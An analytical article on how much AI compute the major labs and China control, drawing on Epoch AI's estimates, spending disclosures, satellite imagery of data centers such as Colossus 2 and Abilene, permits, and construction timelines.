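Anthropic's growth in 2025 is especially uncertain. Epoch AI had no power figure for the end of 2024, so it used Anthropic's cloud bill to estimate 209,000 H100e. The power-based estimate for a year later is 1.19 million, or 5.7 times as much. Some of that increase may come from the change in method, since the cloud bill gives a lower estimate than the power figure for 2025.

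### DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

To estimate DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI starts with Google's fleet. It estimates that about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and then has to guess how much of that DeepMind used.

Alphabet's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. That half includes both chips rented to outside customers and businesses' use of Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, so the split only partly separates DeepMind's compute from the rest. Epoch AI attributes 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half to DeepMind.

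(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

That works out to 1.58 million H100e, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. There is some evidence that DeepMind's allocation is large. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mostly shared AI research, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on R&D. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. But if that were right, DeepMind's training and serving Gemini to consumers could together use the whole non-Cloud half, leaving nothing for Google's other AI systems. Epoch AI says its split involves significant guesswork.

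Meta presents a similar problem because it uses huge numbers of AI chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that these systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the compute Meta added that year went to its frontier lab. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, but this included spending unrelated to AI.

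Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs had about half of Meta's running chips, with a range of 33% to 80%, but calls this "vibe-sy". That share plus a small amount of rented compute gives the lab a total of just under a million H100e.

The estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the most precise, because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips it installed at its two main sites near Memphis. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, equivalent to 276,000 H100e in total. The first part of Colossus 2 added 110,000 Blackwells, or 278,000 H100e. Smaller sites and rented capacity probably contributed about 60,000 H100e more.

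### Which rankings hold up?

Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025 when it launched the dataset in September 2026:

| Lab | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
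| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Its documentation gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, which accounts for a one-in-three chance that a second part of Colossus 2 was already running.

The intervals give almost no evidence about whether OpenAI or DeepMind was first. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 60% chance that OpenAI was ahead. The same rough calculation puts the chance that Anthropic was ahead of Meta's lab at 68%, which is also weak evidence. The evidence is better at the bottom of the table, where there is about a 94% chance that Meta's lab was ahead of SpaceXAI.

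The probability that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic is about 92% on these estimates, even though their intervals overlap. The real probability is probably higher, because both power figures came from OpenAI. If OpenAI used the same definition for both companies, mistaking facility power for IT power would mean that both fleets are smaller than estimated, but their order would not change. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

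### Models on other companies' clouds

The table counts compute differently for OpenAI and Anthropic when a cloud company sells access to their models. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, Microsoft paid for the chips and OpenAI received 20% of the revenue. Anthropic records all of the revenue from such sales, pays for the compute, and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue. Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounting, so it probably leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total but includes it in Anthropic's.

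Applying the same rule to both labs would widen OpenAI's lead. Including Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models could add up to 25% to OpenAI's compute, raising it to about 2.2 million H100e. Excluding the equivalent use from Anthropic's total would cut it by roughly 10%, to about 1.07 million. Anthropic has 68% as much compute as OpenAI in the table, but it would have about 55% if both totals included this compute and about 61% if neither did.

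The argument for counting Microsoft's chips as OpenAI's has since weakened, because OpenAI stopped receiving any share of this revenue after the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

For DeepMind and Meta's lab, even a full list of their parent companies' chips would not settle how much compute each lab uses. If a DeepMind team improves a model that also ranks advertisements, the chips it uses could reasonably count as frontier research or as part of Google's ordinary business. The intervals are wide because of this ambiguity as well as missing data.

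### Most AI compute is somewhere else

The estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, if chips took three months to install. If they took six months, the world total would be smaller, but so would the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab, and the five labs would still have slightly under half. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share alone at 10% to 15%.

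The rest of the world's AI compute runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models (which anyone can download), recommender systems, image and video generators, and other systems. A lab can grow by taking a larger share of the existing supply, so world chip sales are a poor measure of how fast the frontier labs are growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled.

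This can't continue for very long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and kept quadrupling it each year while the total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry could build chips and data centers.

### Spending in 2026

The table is already well out of date. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares this with $433 million in all of 2023 and finds that OpenAI's spending has been growing about 3x per year.

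Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI but probably still spends less on compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent about $3 billion in the first quarter. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts its second-quarter spending at $5.6 billion. If its fourth-quarter spending only matched its third, Anthropic would spend about $28 billion in the year, or 57% of what OpenAI plans to spend, up from 42% of OpenAI's spending in 2025.

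Estimating how many chips this money pays for is harder than it was a year earlier because prices have changed so much. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic told investors this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals.

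Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times what three-year contracts cost in August 2025. Anthropic's $5 billion would rent about 510,000 H100e for a quarter at $4.50, or 1.5 million at $1.50. Anthropic's compute therefore probably grew much less in the third quarter than its bill, which rose 77%.

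Forecasts of Anthropic's capacity also vary widely. In its April memo, OpenAI predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026, while some outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May were for 5 to 6 gigawatts. OpenAI wrote the memo before Anthropic began renting capacity from SpaceX.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing gives much more detail about future purchases. The November 10 amendment lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half is due after 2030.

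The $70.7 billion is the most useful of these figures for judging near-term growth. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would spend about $100 billion over those 12 months. It has already committed to roughly 70% of that, so another year of rapid growth looks likely, though not necessarily fourfold.

The agreements differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. It must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft as they deliver capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). But either side could end the original SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute that its stated total leaves out (EconoTimes, *Anthropic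 Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

The prospectus also shows how much outsiders can miss when they count only announced deals. In September, The Information added up Anthropic's known agreements and got up to $517 billion for at least 14.8 gigawatts, according to *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026). Two months later, Anthropic's own total was over 70% higher. Some of the difference comes from later deals. For example, the tally included up to $45 billion for SpaceX, while the prospectus listed SpaceX agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, the last of them from October.

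Some of the new capacity will be hard to place in a table of owners. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic is leasing more than a gigawatt of TPUs for five years from a company that investors set up to borrow the money and buy them. Other companies own the data centers and lease them to the cloud company Fluidstack, which leases them to Anthropic. Counting every TPU as Google's would therefore include compute that Google neither owns nor uses.

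## What do satellite images, permits and contracts show about data centers being built?

Contracts like Anthropic's are mostly for compute that nobody has installed yet. Before a lab can use it, someone has to build a data center, which usually takes a year or more for the largest sites. Satellite images and permits show how far construction has progressed. They are good evidence of how much power a site can use, but weaker evidence of how many chips it holds, and they often don't show whose models run there.

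Epoch AI publishes its estimates for individual sites. SemiAnalysis sells a model that tracks about 5,000 facilities using property records, permits, public records requests and software that analyzes satellite images, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

### Finding a site

Researchers usually start with a news story, a company announcement or a permit, then look for the building. For example, Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Satellite images of Madison County showed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and the buildings on it matched an Amazon site that Epoch AI had already identified in Indiana.

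A data center looks much like a warehouse from above. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains how to tell them apart. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. A data center usually has cooling equipment with visible fans, rows of backup generators that look like thin rectangles, and a substation, which in the United States tends to be a gray lot full of transformers and steel frames. Most of these features are visible in images with 50-centimeter pixels, but seeing the small fans on a chiller requires pixels of about 30 centimeters or smaller. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, which are enough to show when the land was cleared and when the roof went on.

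FAS divides construction into eight stages: clearing the site, planning the data halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and substations, and commissioning (testing the equipment and starting it up). Analysts can check a company's claims against these stages. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it had moved the end of the "initial project phase" to December 2026.

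Permits can show what a company plans before there is anything to photograph. Backup generators burn diesel, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. The application may also include blueprints and the number of buildings. But someone searching the records for "OpenAI" or "Oracle" could miss documents that name an unfamiliar company instead. At a New Mexico site that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, Acoma, LLC applied for the power plant permits, and Green Chile Ventures signed the gas pipeline agreement. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, think Green Chile is probably an Oracle subsidiary.

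### From cooling equipment to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Epoch AI then calculates:

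IT power = number of units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Dividing the IT power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips.

One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

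Converting to chips requires knowing or guessing which chips a site holds. When the company hasn't said, Epoch AI assumes the site holds the chips its owner was buying one quarter earlier. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs.

### Colossus 2

SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, is a good test because the company later disclosed what was inside. The company, then called xAI, bought a warehouse there in March 2025. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou counted 119 air-cooled chillers on the site by August 22 (*xAI's Colossus 2*, 2025). They estimated their combined capacity at about 200 MW, or 1.7 MW each, and concluded this was enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

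200 MW ÷ 110,000 chips ≈ 1,820 watts per chip

SpaceX's stock market filing later described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with about 210 MW of "compute power", so Ontiveros and colleagues had the right number of chips, though with some luck. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes the 210 MW to mean the power of the servers alone, and adds 14% for other IT equipment to get 239 MW. At that rate, each chip needs about 2,170 watts, and 200 MW would have run only about 92,000.

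Epoch AI thinks this cluster was running by October 19, eight weeks after the chiller count. The site's IT power grew from about 490 MW in April 2026 to 946 MW in June, enough for 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, which makes Colossus 2 the largest AI data center it knows of.

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that Colossus 2 was already the world's first gigawatt training cluster, as Teslarati reported. Epoch AI's imagery showed only about 350 MW of cooling, too little for a gigawatt cluster, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Judging by the later estimates, the site passed a gigawatt of facility power sometime between April and June.

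### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch AI believes that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it estimates at 1,000 MW would usually have a true figure between about 710 and 1,400 MW. Its cooling model's estimates were 77% to 118% of the other figures available for comparison. This comparison makes the model look a little more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI used some of the same data to tune it. Based on product specifications, errors of up to a factor of two are possible, depending on how hard the equipment runs.

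Comparing several sources helps in estimating a data center's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates based on company reports, cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building. Epoch AI settled on 147, or about 1.2 gigawatts for the site's eight buildings.

The larger errors tend to come from misreading the images. Epoch AI once estimated the power capacity of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can be underestimated because they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI also reduced its projection for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e after an industry expert said some of the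 buildings weren't for AI, according to its *Changelog*.

Equipment can also be in place without running. Epoch AI had assumed that Abilene reached about 600 MW of facility power on April 1, 2026. Three weeks later, an Oracle post implied that only about half of that was operating. At Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, all the air-cooled chillers had been disconnected or removed by February 2026, but Epoch AI kept its compute estimate because the cooling towers remained.

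Power is an even weaker guide to compute when nobody knows the chip type. In November 2026 Epoch AI revised the mix of chips it assumed at a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the compute estimate fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, according to Epoch's *AI data centers updates*. A week earlier, a new guess about the chips at a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, had cut its projected compute by 39%.

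According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute because it is hard to extract the number of chips, their type and their power use. They were right about chip types. Power estimates, however, are usually within a factor of 1.4, which seems close enough to be useful as long as they aren't treated as exact measurements. They also measure capacity, and a data center's average power draw is typically only 60% to 80% of its capacity.

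Epoch AI's database is far from complete. In December 2026 it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI estimated was 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it can easily miss sites smaller than 100 MW. A year earlier it covered only 13 sites and about 15% of the world's compute. Because coverage has expanded, the database's total has grown much faster than the world's compute and shouldn't be used to measure its growth rate.

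### How fast is the largest site growing?

The record for compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 set a record in September 2024 with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, and Colossus 2 now has almost 15 times as much compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found slightly slower growth over a longer period, with the performance of the leading systems doubling every nine months between 2019 and 2025.

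Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for power has doubled only every ten months. The difference comes from better chips. Together, the two trends imply that compute per watt at the largest sites doubles about every two years.

It is less certain which site has the most power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, first on November 6, 2026, with 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. Later that month, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by 300 MW, which moved it into first place. Each estimate could be off by 40%, so the original 10% gap was weak evidence of which site was larger.

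Trackers also disagree about what to count. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, as Data Center Richness noted. SemiAnalysis's top two were groups of Google campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, which it counted together because fast networks let Google train a model across several campuses. It estimated that the Columbus group had more than a gigawatt, about half of it for AI. The "first gigawatt AI data center" could therefore be in Indiana, Ohio or Tennessee, depending on whether one counts a single campus or a network of them, and all computing or only AI.

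### From an announcement to a working cluster

A project usually passes through eight steps: a stated target, a letter of intent, a binding contract, permits, construction, a power supply, installed chips and a working cluster. The order varies, and builders often start before they have every permit.

A company can easily announce a capacity target. Musk said on an earnings call in 2026 that SpaceX's capacity would be closer to ten gigawatts than five by the end of 2027, up from 1.4 gigawatts at the time, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. That means at least 7.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's projections for the two Colossus sites add up to about 1.9 gigawatts of IT power, or perhaps 2.6 gigawatts of facility power. The rest would have to come from other sites. Even the fastest gigawatt sites have taken about a year to build,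 so work on several more would need to start by the end of 2026.

SpaceX's nearer target is easier to check. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported it in late September. By the end of November, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 had risen by the equivalent of 363,000 H100s, or about 143,000 Blackwell chips. SpaceX may have added more chips at sites that Epoch AI doesn't track, but the known increase is far short of 660,000.

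Letters of intent aren't binding, and developers publicize plans that are even less firm. Energy Abundance announced a five-gigawatt campus, Data City, with 300 megawatts due in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no physical progress in satellite images. By April 2026, the main Texas grid operator had received requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large projects, mostly data centers, to a grid whose record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Better-known companies also change their plans, as OpenAI did when it paused its planned UK site.

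A binding contract is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on its exit terms. Google's agreement to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX runs until June 2029. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Google could leave after a one-month grace period if SpaceX hadn't delivered the chips by September 30, 2026, and that either company can leave on 90 days' notice after the end of that year. The contract is therefore good evidence that Google wanted more compute in late 2026, but much weaker evidence of who will be using those chips in 2028.

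Permits can reveal a delay long before the company admits one. In June 2026, Oracle told investors that it would deliver its New Mexico campus in the first half of 2027. The campus was going to run on two separate systems of gas turbines. Oracle's applicant proposed to keep each system's nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter rules apply, but state regulators found that the systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026, Oracle gave up on the turbines and switched to fuel cells, which also need gas, and the pipeline had no approved route. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review.

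Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the site to get its first power in 2029, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the whole site will be finished by the end of 2028. The pipeline filings make 2029 look more likely for first power.

A finished building may still be months from use. The developer of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. The shell went up quickly, but an image from December 15 showed workers still installing the second batch of chillers, and only about 25 MW was running. Another developer, Core Scientific, had promised CoreWeave a total of 250 MW across several sites by the same date. In late October, several buildings at its site in Denton, Texas, had no chillers, so the company was clearly going to miss the deadline.

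Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a defined source of power, and approved permits. They also look for orders of transformers and other equipment with long waiting times, because suppliers want deposits. This seems a sensible test of whether a site will exist, though the New Mexico case shows that the predicted date can still be badly wrong. Installed cooling and a working power supply deserve the most weight in estimates of how much compute will be running within the next few months.

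### How long does it take?

In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which actually took between 13 and 16 months.

Ontiveros and colleagues say that Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe needed 15 months to build in Abilene what xAI built in six. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives 12 months for the site's first two buildings, counting from when the walls began to go up. The process is much longer if counted from the purchase of land, and can take more than four years.

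Chips add a further delay, from a few weeks to two quarters after their sale. For a building, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, and allows longer if cooling or power isn't ready. When it has only a completion date from a Texas permit, it adds six months to that date. Comparisons are harder because some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, and others when its first cluster starts running.

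Epoch AI's forecasts show how uncertain the dates are. In November 2025 it named five sites that would probably reach one gigawatt of facility power in 2026. The last column gives its later estimates, converted from IT power to facility power. The dates are approximate because good satellite images can be months apart.

| Site | Forecast for 1 gigawatt | What later estimates show |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | About March 2026 |
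| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | Between April and June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | About 0.8 gigawatts in late November |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | About 0.8 gigawatts in late November |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | About November 1, 2026 |

All five were late by this measure. Epoch AI had called Microsoft's site a borderline case, and part of Meta's shortfall comes from the buildings Epoch AI removed. The other three were roughly two to four months late. All five sites were already under construction and closely watched, so a forecast for a site that is only planned should have a much wider margin of error.

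### Are half of all projects late?

Several widely reported studies in 2026 found that a large share of data centers were behind schedule. SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, concluded that about 40% of the US projects due that year would be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) called much of the announced capacity "bragawatts".

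Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute an estimate from the research firm Sightline Climate that only 5 of the 12 gigawatts of data center capacity due in the United States in 2026 were under construction. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that. They also say that over six months, their forecast of the capacity that North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and their forecast for rented space by less than 5%.

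These findings conflict less than the headlines suggest, because SynMax and the Oxford researchers compare progress with the companies' schedules, while SemiAnalysis ignores schedules it considers unrealistic. It already places those projects in 2028 or later, so its forecast doesn't change when they miss their announced dates. Counting projects rather than capacity also gives a small speculative site the same weight as a huge one. SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* projected that 2026 would fall at least 4 gigawatts short of a 22.6-gigawatt target, which is 18% of the capacity, much less than 40%. Both SynMax and SemiAnalysis sell this kind of data, so each has a reason to claim that its method can detect what others miss.

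The Shackelford County site in Texas, also part of Stargate, is planned as a ten-building, 1.4-gigawatt campus. Tom's Hardware gives its delivery date as the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, only one of which had signs of building work. OpenAI and Oracle said the project was on schedule. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected the first compute there around January 2027 and the tenth building in November 2028. By that estimate, the site is running slightly late if the target was for the first building and about two years late if it was for all ten.

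### Counting the same capacity twice

Adding up announced capacity can count the same project more than once. In September 2025, OpenAI and its partners listed about 7 GW of planned Stargate capacity, including a 600 MW expansion at Abilene, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank Unveil 5 New Stargate AI Data Center Sites*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI later pulled out of the expansion. Epoch AI's database now lists a "Crusoe Abilene Expansion" with Microsoft as owner and user. This appears to be the same project, so adding Microsoft's plans to OpenAI's old total would count it twice.

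Renting also causes double counting, even when nobody changes their plans. SpaceX includes Colossus 1 in its capacity, while Anthropic announced the same site as more than 300 MW of new compute for itself. The safest approach is to count each building once and record separately who owns the chips and who uses them.

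## How much compute does China have, and what does the gap show?

Chinese companies probably had access to AI chips equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s in early 2026, roughly 14% of the world's AI compute. This estimate comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, and could easily be off by a million H100 equivalents. Yet in December 2026 the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American ones. Either model performance depends less on compute than the difference in chips would imply, or the chip counts leave out something important.

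China's compute is harder to measure because the methods that work for American companies rely on published accounts. Huawei, which makes most of China's AI chips, doesn't publish how many it produces. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that the largest tenant of Chinese data centers files no American-style annual report, and that several of the biggest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. They found published estimates of China's data center capacity that differed by a factor of 15. Their own count, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is just over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States. Both figures cover data centers of every kind, so they don't show how much power goes to AI.

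### Adding up the sources

ChinaTalk estimated each source of compute separately:

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

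The range for the total is too wide. Its low end matches the sum of the four low ends and its high end matches the sum of the four high ends, which would be right only if all four errors always went in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a fairer 90% range is about 2.2 to 4 million.

In a companion article, Nick Corvino checked the total by working backward from the compute needed to train and serve China's models, and also got about 2.8 million. Both methods have large errors, so the close agreement is partly luck.

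The other check is a Chinese government speech, pointed out by a ChinaTalk reader, that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 billion trillion operations per second at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. But *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official figure for June 2025 that is half as large, and the research firm IDC had expected growth of about a third by December. The two official figures may measure different things.

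Published figures for China's share of world compute vary mainly because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gave China about 15% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and the United States about 75%, but those figures are old and based on limited coverage of Chinese systems. Epoch AI's later estimate of chip ownership gave Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025. It counts Nvidia's official sales to China and Huawei's chips, but doesn't explicitly model smuggling. ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Huawei alone come to about 6% of the world total, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The higher figure of 14% is more useful for judging what Chinese labs can build, because it includes smuggled and rented chips.

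### Legal and smuggled chips

Legally sold chips are the easiest part of China's compute to estimate, because Nvidia reported revenue from chips it designed for China. After the United States restricted the A100 in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections between chips. New rules stopped those sales a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 and had sold about 1.5 million of them to China by April 2025.

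The H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, but this understates their value for serving users because their memory is fast. ChinaTalk considers them arguably better than H100s for inference.

Legal sales could also grow quickly if US policy changed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, allowing exports of three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those exports would also roughly double ChinaTalk's total.

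Smuggling estimates are much weaker. For 2024, ChinaTalk used the think tank CNAS's median of 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it ran its own simulation based on reported cases, including a Financial Times report that smugglers had brought in at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips in one quarter. The simulation's median rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Since one criminal case raised the estimate by 30%, the estimate mostly reflects which smugglers got caught.

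### Huawei's output

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from its supply of memory, because high-bandwidth memory is the part it has most trouble getting. For 2026, the median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips:

- 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can already make in large numbers.
- 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025.
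- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 use other smuggled memory.

The total matches Huawei's expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The match is only limited support for the estimate, because half of the estimate comes from another press report about Huawei's plans.

Those 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. The share reaches only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's intervals. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference at roughly 25 times. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has far less computing power. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

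The real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature. The Chinese developer iFlytek trains on Huawei's Ascend 910B, which is rated slightly faster than Nvidia's A800. According to the South China Morning Post, iFlytek said the 910B had reached 73% of the A800's training efficiency, up from 25% at the end of the previous year. Because the hardware hadn't changed, a count in H100e would not have shown this improvement.

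China's share of world compute is probably falling. To keep a 14% share of just the compute that Nvidia ships in 2026, Chinese companies would need another 3.2 million H100e. Huawei would supply 0.9 million, leaving 2.3 million to come from smaller Chinese chipmakers, legal imports, smuggling and rental. That is more than ChinaTalk's total estimate for smuggled and rented chips.

### Horinger, seen from above

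Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site had 81,000 H100 equivalents (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2.

They began with satellite images of the site's three zones, which contain nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, so they excluded it. The other two zones had four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts (MW) of IT power.

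Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the tower fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Three buildings seemed to be operating, and they expected the fourth to start by December.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts only part of the site's capacity because only about 76% of racks in the area are reportedly in use. That leaves 170 MW in the three running buildings. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, at 0.76 H100e each, and 8,000 older 910Bs.

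The chip mix and the number of empty racks are both guesses, but an error in either couldn't come close to closing the gap, because even the top of the interval is about a tenth of Colossus 2's compute. Using Epoch AI's newer, higher estimate for Colossus 2, Horinger has 5.5% as much compute.

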